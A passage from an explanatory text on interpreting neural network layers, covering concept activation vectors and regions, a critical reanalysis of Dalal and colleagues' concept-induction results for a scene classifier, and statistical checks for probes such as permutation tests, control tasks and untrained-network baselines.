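ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, nᵢ)

where p₁ to p_N are the activation vectors of the positive examples, n₁ to n_N are those of the negative ones, and Σ here means adding up over all N examples. The function κ, called a kernel, measures how close two points are. A radial kernel depends only on the distance between them, and the usual choice is the Gaussian one:

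κ(h, h′) = exp(−(γ‖h − h′‖)²)

It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls quickly towards zero as they move apart. The number γ sets how quickly.

With one example from each corner of the square and γ = 1, the tiger at (1, 1) contributes 0.78 at the point (1, 1.5), the zebra almost nothing, the lion 0.11 and the cow 0.01. Subtracting half the lion and cow sum from half the tiger and zebra sum gives a density of about 0.33, so the point counts as striped. The density is −0.33 at (1, 2.5), which is nearer the lion, and zero at the centre of the square.

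The points with positive density form the concept activation region, or CAR. In the example, it consists of two opposite quarters of the plane, which no linear classifier could produce. Calculating the density for a new input requires comparing that input with every example, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar define the region with an SVM that uses the same kernel. The SVM gives each example its own weight and adds a bias. It sets many of the weights to zero, so each new input is compared with fewer examples.

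They also prove that rotating the activation space doesn't change the result. A rotation preserves all distances, and the SVM's training uses the activations only through a radial kernel, which depends only on distances. Training therefore finds the same example weights and bias, and every input gets the same answer. This property is sensible, but an ordinary linear SVM with a penalty on ‖w‖ has it too, so it isn't a reason to prefer regions over lines. Multiplying one unit's activations by ten does change the distances, so rescaling the units matters for regions as well as for lines.

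### How much a curved boundary gains

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions against linear classifiers in three networks. One classified handwritten digits, with four concepts such as "loop" and "vertical line". Another classified heartbeats as normal or abnormal, with four types of irregularity as concepts. The third, an Inception network, identified 200 species of bird, with 112 visual attributes as concepts. For each concept and each of several layers, they trained both kinds of classifier on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested them on 100 new ones, half positive and half negative. They repeated this ten times on fresh samples for the digits and heartbeats.

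The regions were clearly more accurate than the linear classifiers, especially in the later layers. In the last hidden layer of the bird network, they averaged 93%. When Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the bird experiment with a ResNet-50, the gap was smaller, with 89% for regions and 87% for linear classifiers (each ±1 point).

They attribute the pattern to layer size, since a flat boundary is easier to find in a space with many dimensions and later layers tend to have fewer. The digit network fits this explanation well. Its last hidden layer has only five units for ten digits, and "loop" covers 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9, so the classifier has to separate five clusters from five others in five dimensions. This problem is similar to the example of the striped animals in their square.

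The bird network doesn't fit this explanation. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 units, enough for a flat boundary to separate 400 training examples perfectly in almost every case. If the linear classifier does worse there, its boundary must carry over less well to new pictures. Part of the gap may also come from the training procedures, since the linear classifiers were trained step by step with a fixed learning rate and the regions with a standard SVM solver. A linear SVM would have made a cleaner comparison.

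Other results from the same paper suggest that a line is often enough. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar looked for the five grades doctors use to describe how likely a tumour is to spread. With a linear kernel, accuracy on new patients ranged from 90% to 100%. On the 64-unit scene layer of Dalal and colleagues, lines and regions performed about equally well on average.

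In a further test, on a network that classifies film reviews, a region for "positive adjective" correctly classified 87% of new examples. This result is hard to interpret because the examples without the concept came from a collection of poems, so the concept classifier may have learned to recognise poetry.

### Choosing between a line and a region

A line is the better choice when the researcher wants to use the concept after measuring it, because it yields one direction for the whole layer. That direction can be compared with those of other concepts or added to an activation vector to see what changes. A region gives only a local direction at each point, from the slope of the density. In the example with the animals, the direction towards "striped" from a lion differs from the direction from a cow.

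A region is the better choice when the examples form several clusters and the question is only whether the layer distinguishes the concept. But if γ is too large, the classifier draws a small separate region around each training example, so it fits the training set perfectly but learns little about new inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar saw something similar on the digits, where a Matérn kernel was perfect in training but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on held-out examples. Extensive tuning is probably unnecessary, since it did not improve their accuracy on the birds. The number of examples matters more. On the digits, accuracy kept rising until there were about 200 positives and 200 negatives.

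Training both classifiers takes little extra effort because they use the same table of activations. The researcher should report both scores, because picking the higher one after seeing the test results favours lucky splits. Small gaps are not meaningful, because with 80 test pictures a difference of two percentage points is less than two pictures. If the region classifier stays well ahead of the linear one over several random splits, the positives that the linear one misses are worth examining. These may be mostly one kind of picture, such as crosswalks at night. The researcher can then treat night-time crosswalks as a separate concept, and a linear classifier may work both for them and for the remaining crosswalks.

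## A worked case: 64 units scored one at a time and all together

Dalal and colleagues applied both methods to the same layer, first in 2024 and at greater length in the 2026 journal version. They report the unit and layer results separately and don't compare them concept by concept, but their tables contain most of the data needed for that comparison.

The network sorts photographs into ten scenes: bathroom, bedroom, building facade, conference room, dining room, highway, kitchen, living room, skyscraper and street. Dalal and colleagues trained six network designs on 6,187 photographs from ADE20K and kept ResNet50V2, which classified 86.46% of the validation photographs correctly. None of the other five exceeded 54%. The network never received ADE20K's object tags, which were used only to name units afterwards.

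They then ran 1,370 photographs through the network and saved the activations of its 64-unit dense layer. Fourteen units stayed at zero for every photograph, which left 50 to label.

### One unit at a time

Dalal and colleagues chose each unit's examples as they had for the crosswalk unit, with cut-offs at 80% and 20% of the unit's highest activation. They call these cut-offs their best guess. An early pilot, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023), had compared three choices, including one that counted everything from 50% upwards as positive and only exact zeros as negative. Concept induction then labelled each of the 64 units. Seventeen units got a single concept, such as "crosswalk", and 33 got a pair, such as "toothbrush, pipage", which means that both should be present.

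To test a label, they searched Google Images for it. They used 80% of the pictures to confirm the label and kept 20% for a statistical test. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activated the unit, regardless of how often other pictures did, and 20 units met this criterion.

The search for "crosswalk", the label of unit 1, returned 233 pictures. Of the 186 used for confirmation, 165 activated the unit, a target activation rate of 88.7%. The non-target rate, measured on the pictures for all the other labels, was 28.9%.

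The statistical test, Mann–Whitney, ranks all the pictures by activation and checks whether the target pictures rank higher than chance would explain. Of the 47 crosswalk pictures kept for the test, 43 activated unit 1. The mean activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for everything else, a difference far too large to be chance (z = −8.92, p < 0.00001). Nineteen of the 20 units passed at the 5% level, and only unit 0, "building", failed (p = 0.0995).

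The test had enough pictures that a unit could pass with a very weak preference for a concept. Unit 18, "slope", passed with z = −2.03 and p = 0.02. With 35 slope pictures and nearly 700 others, that z-score means a random slope picture activates the unit more than a random other picture only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference.

### What counts as an activation

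According to the captions in both versions, a picture activates a unit if it produces at least 80% of the unit's highest activation, but this is impossible given the numbers for unit 1. Dalal and colleagues recorded a maximum of 10.90 for it in 2023, so the cut-off would be 8.72. If 43 of 47 crosswalk pictures had reached 8.72, their median activation would be at least that high, but it was 4.13.

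Another table in the 2026 version explains the discrepancy. It gives the share of non-target pictures that activate a unit above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of its maximum. The "above zero" figures match the main results, often to the third decimal. For "building", both tables give 72.328%. The activation rates therefore count every picture that activated the unit at all.

"Confirmed" therefore means much less than it seems to, only that the unit was active for at least 80% of the pictures. Unit 43, "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), was active for 95.5% of its own pictures and 85.0% of all the others.

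Raising the threshold removes most stray activations. Only 6.8% of non-target pictures activate unit 1 above 20% of its maximum, and only 1.5% activate it above 40%. But a higher threshold also misses crosswalks. The median activation for the 47 crosswalk pictures is 4.13, so more than half of them would fall below the 40% threshold of 4.36.

Dalal and colleagues mistakenly treat these non-target rates as "error margins" for a unit's label. They found that 12.4% of pictures without a buffet pushed unit 62 above 20% of its maximum, and they infer that when the unit activates this strongly, "buffet" is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. But that error rate also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose that one photograph in 100 shows a buffet and activates the unit. About 12 of the other 99 will also activate it, so 12 of the 13 activations are false alarms. The 12.4% would be roughly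 right only if half of all photographs showed buffets.

They also checked the margins on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after paying online workers to fill in missing object labels. For most units, stray activations were no more frequent in these photographs than in the web pictures, at least at low thresholds. But unit 1, the crosswalk unit, exceeded 40% of its maximum on 9.8% of the photographs without a crosswalk, compared with 1.5% of the web pictures. The paper still lists this margin as confirmed. It also describes the overall improvement as significant at all four thresholds, although the p-value for the highest threshold is 0.058.

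### All the units together

For the whole-layer scores, Dalal and colleagues trained a linear and a curved concept classifier for each concept. An overview in the 2026 version suggests that they trained these only for confirmed labels, but the results include "fire hydrant" and many other labels that were not confirmed. They also scored the concepts that CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 had proposed for the same units. The table gives the average accuracy on test pictures.

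| Source of the concepts | Number of concepts | Linear (CAV) | Curved (CAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 69 | 91.54% | 91.50% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.60% | 92.59% |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.57% | 88.87% |

GPT-4's lower average comes mostly from its vaguer labels. With the linear classifier, "indoor home setting" got 67% and "outdoor urban scene" 73%, while "bicycle" and "eyeglasses" both got about 99%, higher than any concept from the other two sources.

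The curved scores may be slightly too high. Dalal and colleagues tried values of γ, the kernel setting, from 0.1 to 50 and chose 5.7 for its "validation performance", but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they compared the values on the test pictures, the test scores will tend to be too high. There is some reason to suspect this, because for two thirds of the concept-induction concepts the curved classifier did better on the test pictures than on the training pictures, and classifiers normally do a little worse on new examples. There may be another explanation, such as the training figures being averages from cross-validation, in which each part of the training set takes a turn as test data.

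A larger uncertainty is that Dalal and colleagues don't say where the negative pictures came from. Easy negatives, such as pictures of kitchens for the concept "fire hydrant", would inflate the scores.

### The same concepts in both sets of results

The activation rates and the accuracies can't be compared directly, because a target rate counts only pictures that show the concept, while accuracy also counts pictures without it. A unit that was active for every picture would have a target rate of 100% and would detect nothing. For "slope", the unit's target rate of 92.1% is higher than the 88.6% accuracy of the layer's linear classifier, but this doesn't show that the single unit detects the concept better than the whole layer.

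The two rates together can be turned into an accuracy. Suppose we answer "present" whenever the unit is active and test this rule on equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept. Its accuracy is

(target rate + 100% − non-target rate) / 2

For unit 1, this is (88.7 + 100 − 28.9)/2 = 79.9%. Equal numbers are a reasonable assumption because the classifiers' test sets seem to have been balanced. The reported accuracies for "crosswalk", 93.61% and 94.68%, match 88 and 89 correct answers out of 94, which is twice the 47 crosswalk pictures kept for testing. The same calculation works for "skyscraper" and "slope".

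| Concept | Unit | Target rate | Non-target rate | Accuracy of the unit | Layer, linear | Layer, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 1 | 88.7% | 28.9% | 79.9% | 93.6% | 94.7% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 72.2% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Slope | 18 | 92.1% | 69.9% | 61.1% | 88.6% | 87.1% |
| Toothbrush and pipage | 7 | 75.9% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 82.1% | 78.6% |
| Pipage alone | none | – | – | – | 73.9% | 78.3% |
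| Fire hydrant | 20 | 5.7% | 13.2% | 46.2% | 92.5% | 96.3% |

The layer does better than the unit in every row where both have a score, and the order of the concepts changes. "Slope" and "skyscraper" have higher target rates than "crosswalk", but their units are also active for more than half of everything else, which makes them worse detectors.

"Fire hydrant" is the extreme case. Hydrant pictures activate unit 20 less often than other pictures do, so answering "hydrant" whenever the unit is active is slightly worse than guessing. The linear classifier still got about 74 of 80 test pictures right and the curved one about 77, so someone who relied on the unit's label would be wrong to conclude that the layer can't detect hydrants.

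GPT-4's label for unit 20, "street scene", suggests what went wrong. The label has a target rate of 68.9% and a non-target rate of 14.3%, or an accuracy of 77%, so the unit probably responds to streets. Street photographs in ADE20K sometimes contain hydrants, and a search over lists of objects can pick the hydrant as what distinguishes them. But a web search for "fire hydrant" returns many close-ups that show little of the street.

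"Pipage", an old word for piping, has the lowest whole-layer scores of the 69 concept-induction concepts. No unit was labeled "pipage" alone. Unit 7's label was the pair "toothbrush, pipage", and its pictures came from a search for both words. Dalal and colleagues split such pairs before the main layer analysis, so for units with paired labels, the single-unit and whole-layer results cover different concepts. Unit 7's result should be compared with the whole-layer score for the pair, which appears only in the 2024 version.

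These examples could be unusual, so this comparison covers all 14 concepts that served as a unit's whole label. Seven had at least one confirmed unit: building, crosswalk, night table, slope, skyscraper, central reservation and road. The other seven had none: river water, stem, fire hydrant, fire escape, side rail, casserole and sideboard. The linear whole-layer scores average 91.3% in both groups. For these concepts, whether a unit's label was confirmed did not indicate how well the whole layer distinguished the pictures.

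The single-unit and whole-layer results show some connection among the pairs. The 12 confirmed pairs average 91.8% on the whole layer, and the 19 failed pairs with a published score average 87.1%. Many of the failed pairs are odd combinations, such as "manhole, left arm" and "pillar, stretcher". A search for one of these probably returns a mix of unrelated pictures, which would lower both the unit's target rate and the classifier's accuracy.

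### What a fair comparison needs

The converted accuracies are still unfair to the units, partly because the rule counts any activation above zero as a "yes", while the classifier learns its own threshold. For unit 1, a threshold of 20% of the maximum would cut the stray activations from 28% to 7%, and might well lose few enough crosswalks to be worthwhile.

Another unit may also detect a concept better than the unit named after it. Dalal and colleagues show that some pictures from the search for fire hydrants wrongly activated the crosswalk unit. Unit 1 could easily be a better hydrant detector than unit 20, but the published rates don't show how often each unit responds to each concept.

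Finally, the negatives differ. The non-target rates come from the pictures for all the other labels, but the source of the classifiers' negatives is unspecified. If those negatives were easier, the layer would look better than it is.

A researcher who has trained a concept classifier can fix all this with the saved activations. For each of the 64 units, the researcher finds the threshold and direction that best classify the training rows. The direction matters because a unit's activation may fall when the concept appears. The researcher then takes the unit that does best on those rows and scores it on the same test rows as the concept classifier. Any remaining difference between the two scores is a gain from combining units. For this layer, the gain is probably smaller than the 14 points in the table for "crosswalk" and the 46 for "fire hydrant", but we can't tell how much smaller from the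 published figures.

### Which source of concepts did best

The whole-layer scores don't support Dalal and colleagues' conclusion that concept induction was the best of the three sources. CLIP-Dissect's average was slightly higher than concept induction's with both kinds of classifier, and a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.90 for linear and 0.38 for curved).

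Because concept induction produced more concepts, they compare its best 22 with all 22 from CLIP-Dissect. This raises concept induction's linear average from 91.5% to 96.0%. But the best third of almost any list will have a higher average than the whole of a similar list. The best seven of CLIP-Dissect's 22 concepts, the same share, average 95.6%.

The same problem affects the counts of "high relevance" concepts, those with an accuracy of at least 90%. Concept induction has 46 and CLIP-Dissect has 17, but these are 67% and 77% of their lists. Splitting the pairs also lengthened the concept induction list, turning 46 distinct labels into 69 concepts. It raised the average score with the linear classifier too, from 88.9% for the 31 pairs in the 2024 version to 91.5% for the separate concepts.

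GPT-4 did worse on the whole layer, but not by a clear margin. It differed significantly from concept induction only with linear classifiers (p = 0.03) and from CLIP-Dissect only with curved ones (p = 0.049). Neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.008.

The ranking of the three methods on single units depends on whether repeated labels are counted. GPT-4's labels were confirmed for 27 units, concept induction's for 20 and CLIP-Dissect's for eight. Counting each label only once gives 14, 19 and five. Dalal and colleagues prefer to ignore duplicates, which makes sense for judging the variety of concepts but less sense for judging whether labels fit their units, because several units may really respond to kitchens. They also report that 25 of GPT-4's 27 units passed the statistical test, but the true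 number is probably 26. For unit 31 they give z = −2.4 and p = 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to p = 0.0164.

With concept induction, a person can follow the logic behind each label, an advantage that these numbers don't measure. But it needs photographs with lists of objects, which CLIP-Dissect doesn't, and people may prefer other labels. In a separate experiment, Dalal and colleagues asked 265 people which of two lists of concepts better described the difference between two groups of photographs. People chose GPT-4's list 63% of the time over concept induction's.

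### Repeating the study

Members of the same research group have since repeated the single-unit scoring on other networks and data, but without scoring a whole layer. The comparison above is therefore based on one trained network.

The closest repetition is *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, which used the same ten scenes and the same design. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler retrained ResNet50V2 to a validation accuracy of 87.5%. They found that 19 units passed the confirmation step and 15 of those passed the statistical test, compared with 20 and 19 in the original.

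They note that unit 22 changed from "skyscraper" to "bus and autobus" and attribute this to randomness in training. If the new layer started from different random weights, its unit 22 has no particular connection to the old unit 22, so a different label is unsurprising. Comparing the two lists of labels is more informative. The method again found labels for roughly as many units, but most of the labels are different. Of the original 19 confirmed labels, only "skyscraper", "night table" and "mountain, bushes" appear in exactly the same form among the new ones, and "crosswalk" is gone.

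No unit in the retrained network carried the "crosswalk" label any more, but a whole-layer score would have shown whether the information had survived. If a linear classifier had still got about 94% for "crosswalk", the information would have been there, whereas a drop would have meant that the network had learned something different.

Akkamahadevi and colleagues also tried four other sets of scenes. In a set of ten that included snowy mountains, 17 of 23 units passed the statistical test, but ten of those 17 had the same label, "mountain". The confirmation step is easy to pass. Another unit in this network, "counter and bulletin board", was confirmed even though it was active for 97.5% of its own pictures and 96.9% of the others, and only the statistical test rejected it. A second set of ten scenes gave 15 successful labels. With 30 scenes, all 19 confirmed units passed the test. With 50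 scenes, only eight units were confirmed, and seven of them passed. The researchers suggest that some scenes had too few photographs, and that units may have to respond to several kinds of scene when there are so many. Such sharing would hurt single-unit labels much more than a whole-layer score, but they did not measure the whole-layer score.

*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025) changed both the photographs and the network. It used ten scenes from the SUN2012 collection and the InceptionV3 network, which reached a validation accuracy of 92.71%. It confirmed 32 of the 64 units, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. "Crosswalk" appeared again, this time for unit 47, with a target rate of 81.25% and a non-target rate of 23.42%, similar to the rates for the original unit 1.

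Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 units with 19 in the original study, but 19 was the number of distinct labels. The original had 20 confirmed units, and the new study has 24 distinct labels, so the improvement is from 20 to 32 units or from 19 to 24 labels. Six of the 32 units are labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes that the network learned to recognise.

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) extended the method to text in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*. They trained a network to sort news into four topics, with 90% accuracy, and examined its 64-unit dense layer. They took the words that stood out in the texts that strongly activated each unit and matched them to nouns in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning. They could assess 53 units. GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences with each unit's concepts and 20 without, and 31 units passed confirmation on half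 of these sentences. On the other half, 25 of the 31 again had a target rate of at least 80%, and 23 of those passed the Mann–Whitney test.

The labels are close to the topics themselves. Several units share "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad", which fits world news, and others share "software, code, internet", which fits science and technology. We learn less from these labels about how the layer stores finer concepts than we do from a label like "crosswalk" in a network that sorts scenes.

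Some of the z-scores also contradict the activation results. For 20 of the 25 units, Das and colleagues report z = −3.7796, the most extreme value possible with ten sentences against ten, which requires every sentence with the concept to activate the unit more than every sentence without it. But for 15 of these units, at least one sentence with the concept fell below the activation threshold while at least one without it exceeded the threshold. These results can't both be true of the same 20 sentences, so the z-scores are not reliable evidence that the units separate their concepts perfectly.

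## Checking that a high score says something about the network

A classifier that used all 64 units recognised fire hydrants with 96% accuracy, although the unit named after hydrants was no help. The network may have learned something about hydrants, but the score could also come from a lucky test set, a very flexible classifier, or information that was already easy to read from the pictures before the network processed them.

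### How far luck can move the score

The curved classifier's accuracy for hydrants was 0.9625, which fits 77 correct answers out of 80. Another 80 pictures would probably have given a slightly different figure. For an accuracy p on n test pictures, the Wilson interval shows which true accuracies are compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.99. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when p is this close to 1. Here it gives an upper limit of 1.004, although accuracy cannot exceed 1.

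The linear classifier scored 0.925, which is three fewer pictures correct than the curved one. If both classifiers had the same test pictures, the best comparison counts the pictures that only one of them got right. At best for the curved boundary, it alone got three pictures right and the line alone got none. Even then, two equally good classifiers would produce a split this one-sided one time in four, the same chance as three coin tosses all landing the same way. The scores therefore give no reason to think that hydrants need a curved boundary.

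Luck matters more when a researcher ranks many concepts. Suppose each of the 69 concepts from concept induction had 80 test pictures and a true accuracy of 91.5%, their actual linear average. Chance alone would spread their scores from roughly 84% to 98%, so the order near the top of the ranking means little. The 73.9% for "pipage" is too low to be due to chance.

The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test pictures. It also assumes that the pictures are independent, so ten photographs of one hydrant should count as far fewer than ten independent pictures.

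### How much a flat boundary can fit by itself

Three points on paper can be given two labels in eight ways, and a straight line can separate the labels in every case unless the points lie in a row. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, and a line can separate the labels in at most 14 of them. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those where opposite corners share a label, as with the striped animals in the earlier example.

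The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out the general count. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives it in a form that suits a classifier with a bias. In a space with n dimensions, a flat boundary can split m points in at most

2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)]

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Points in general position, meaning without special alignments such as three in a row on paper, reach this maximum.

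*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the reasoning. Suppose a boundary splits some points and we add a new one. If the boundary can pass through the new point without changing the old split, tilting it slightly can put that point on either side, so one split becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can only be on one side. The number of splits that double equals the number of ways to split the old points in a space with one dimension fewer. In the plane, three points have 8 splits and 6 of them double when a fourth point is added, which gives 8 + 6 = 14.

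In 64 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce every labelling of up to 65 points and exactly half of all labellings of 130. If a linear classifier perfectly separates 60 training pictures, that is therefore no evidence that the labels are related to the activations, because it could also separate them perfectly if the labels were random. With 320 training rows, fewer than one random labelling in 10²⁷ is separable, so perfect separation would show that the labels are related to the activations.

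*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points not in general position allow fewer splits. In the worked case, if the 14 units that stayed at zero for every photograph are also zero for the web pictures, the points occupy only 50 dimensions, and the limits fall to 51 and 102.

Curved boundaries can fit more labellings than flat ones. According to *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026), the same kind of count applies to them, with the number of features in the boundary's formula replacing the number of units. A boundary that uses all 64 activations, their squares and their pairwise products has 2,144 features, so it can typically fit any labelling of 2,145 points. A boundary that uses a Gaussian kernel can fit any labelling of any number of distinct points. Perfect training accuracy for a concept activation region is therefore not evidence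 that the layer encodes the concept.

None of this raises the score on new pictures. If the labels are random, even a classifier that fits every training row will get about half of a balanced test set right.

### Shuffled labels

A permutation test checks whether the whole procedure really gives 50% when there is nothing to find. The researcher shuffles the labels among the 400 rows, repeats every step from the split to the final score, and does this B times. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the p-value as

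(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 includes the real result among the possible outcomes and keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles B. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, found brain regions that seemed to respond. Testing 69 concepts carries a similar risk of false positives. A standard correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/69 for each concept, which takes at least 1,379 shuffles per concept. This still takes little compute for a 64-unit layer and a linear classifier.

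The shuffling test is hardly necessary for a score of 77 correct answers out of 80, because guessing would do that well less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. Shuffling is more useful for scores near 60% and for finding flaws in the procedure. If a researcher picks the kernel setting γ by looking at the test pictures, the same mistake will raise the average score of the shuffled runs above 50%.

But shuffling the labels one row at a time can't expose duplicates. When two photographs of the same crosswalk fall on opposite sides of the split, recognising the crosswalk helps only if their labels match, and after shuffling they usually don't. The researcher has to shuffle such photographs as a group so that their labels still match.

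This kind of shuffling also doesn't measure how flexible a classifier is. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) subtracts the average accuracy over ten shuffles from the real accuracy and calls the difference selectivity. On a balanced test set with two labels, the shuffled accuracy is about 50% whether the classifier is rigid or flexible, so subtracting it adds no information.

### Control tasks

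Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a random task that a classifier can learn and carry over to new examples. They worked with ELMo, a language network that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and gave it to all occurrences of that word. A classifier can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

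Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer, with accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

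The large neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the control task. Most of its extra capacity was therefore unnecessary for identifying parts of speech but could be used to memorise words. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help, although it was the most popular way to keep such classifiers from overfitting.

Photographs don't recur as words do, so a control task for images needs another kind of group that appears in both training and test rows, such as the scene. The researcher can give each of the ten scenes a random label and test how well a linear classifier learns these labels. In a layer trained to separate the scenes, the classifier will probably do very well. If it does, it could also score highly on any concept that closely follows the scene.

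A variation in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this more directly. It uses internal states from different points in a language model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting a state will make another run succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. The classifiers trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, on average by 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

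The same shuffle works for scenes. The researcher shuffles the crosswalk labels among the street pictures, then among the highway pictures, and so on. A classifier trained on these shuffled labels can learn only which scenes tend to have crosswalks, so a classifier trained on the real labels should score clearly higher. If web pictures have no scene labels, the researcher can use the network's own prediction as the scene. If every picture shows a street, this is the same as shuffling the labels across all the pictures.

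A control task rules out only the shortcut that its groups represent. For example, a classifier that relies on wet asphalt can pass a control task built around scenes. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to mean that a representation really encodes the property.

Low selectivity isn't conclusive either, because control tasks attribute all success on random labels to the classifier, even though the layer also contributes by making the words easy to identify. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although knowing a language partly consists of remembering words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. It was the least selective of the probes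 compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite conclusion.

### An untrained network, the raw picture and the earlier network

Random weights mix a network's inputs but do not necessarily destroy the information in them, so a classifier may be able to detect a concept from the activations of a network that has learned nothing. To check whether a high score depends on training, the researcher gives the same pictures to an untrained copy of the network and trains the same kind of classifier on its activations. The researcher repeats this with several copies that have different random weights, then uses the permutation formula to calculate a p-value from the scores.

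This comparison can change the conclusion. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear classifiers used the layers of BERT, another language network, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than those using 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. BERT's advantage over the copies did grow in later layers, so the result doesn't prove that it learned nothing about sentiment. When the classifiers predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

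Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained word vectors at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers eventually did clearly better than the random ones, but comparing them only with guessing would have overstated what they added, because much of the information was already in the word vectors.

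It is worth randomising both the labels and the representations, because the two controls can lead to different conclusions in practice, although *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that they are equivalent. Hewitt and Liang's linear classifier scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Judged by accuracy, training had added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. They attribute this to the untrained network making the words themselves easier to identify, so the classifier could rely on them.

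A classifier trained directly on the pictures shows whether the concept was already easy to read from them. But the scene network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers each. With 320 training rows, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of such inputs and may do badly on new pictures for that reason alone. Shrinking each picture to an 8 × 8 grey thumbnail gives 64 numbers, as many as the layer produces. If a classifier trained on the thumbnails scores nearly as well as one trained on the layer, the concept depends on a coarse pattern of light and dark, such as sky above road. If it scores badly, finer detail matters, but an untrained network might still pass that detail on.

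The third comparison is with the ImageNet version that Dalal and colleagues started from, since a high score for hydrants could be left over from the ImageNet training. The standard ResNet50V2 has no 64-unit layer near its output, so the researcher has to add one with random weights and repeat the measurement for several random draws. If hydrants also score 96% in this added layer, the scene training preserved the information but didn't create it. A much lower score would suggest that the scene training made hydrants easier to detect from the layer's activations, but not that the network needs them to recognise streets.

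### Redrawing the negatives

A score may change when a different set of negatives is used. The direction is even less certain, since the SVM's directions in ResNet-50 had an average similarity of 0.40 between redraws of the negatives.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks as the number of negative examples grows. They kept the positive examples fixed, drew N negatives at random, and added up the variances of all the entries in the resulting CAV. For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, they proved under some technical conditions that this total falls in proportion to 1/N, so using four times as many negatives halves the typical deviation. They derived similar results for CAVs computed with SVMs or as differences between averages.

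They then varied N from 10 to 300 on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, training 50 CAVs at each size. The variance fell roughly as 1/N in every case, for both CAVs and concept activation regions. In their tabular data example, the difference between averages gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computation.

More negatives did not always stabilise scores based on the CAV. TCAV, a common measure of a concept's influence, is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for that class. Its variance often stopped falling as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images on which the step has almost no effect, because a tiny change in the CAV can turn a slight rise into a slight fall. Averaging TCAV over s independent draws reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. With 2,000 available negatives,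 Wenkmann and Garreau would therefore use them all at once for a stable CAV, but divide them among several runs for a stable TCAV score.

A whole-layer score counts how many pictures fall on the correct side of a boundary. Pictures close to the boundary can change sides between runs, which changes the score. Repeating the measurement ten or twenty times, each time with a new draw of negatives and a new split of the data, will show how much the score varies. The researcher should report the average and the range.

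As the number of negative examples N grows, the CAV approaches a limit that depends on the source of those examples, so a badly chosen source gives a stable but misleading direction. The theory also doesn't account for variation from the positive examples, which adding negatives can't reduce.

### Counting the effort

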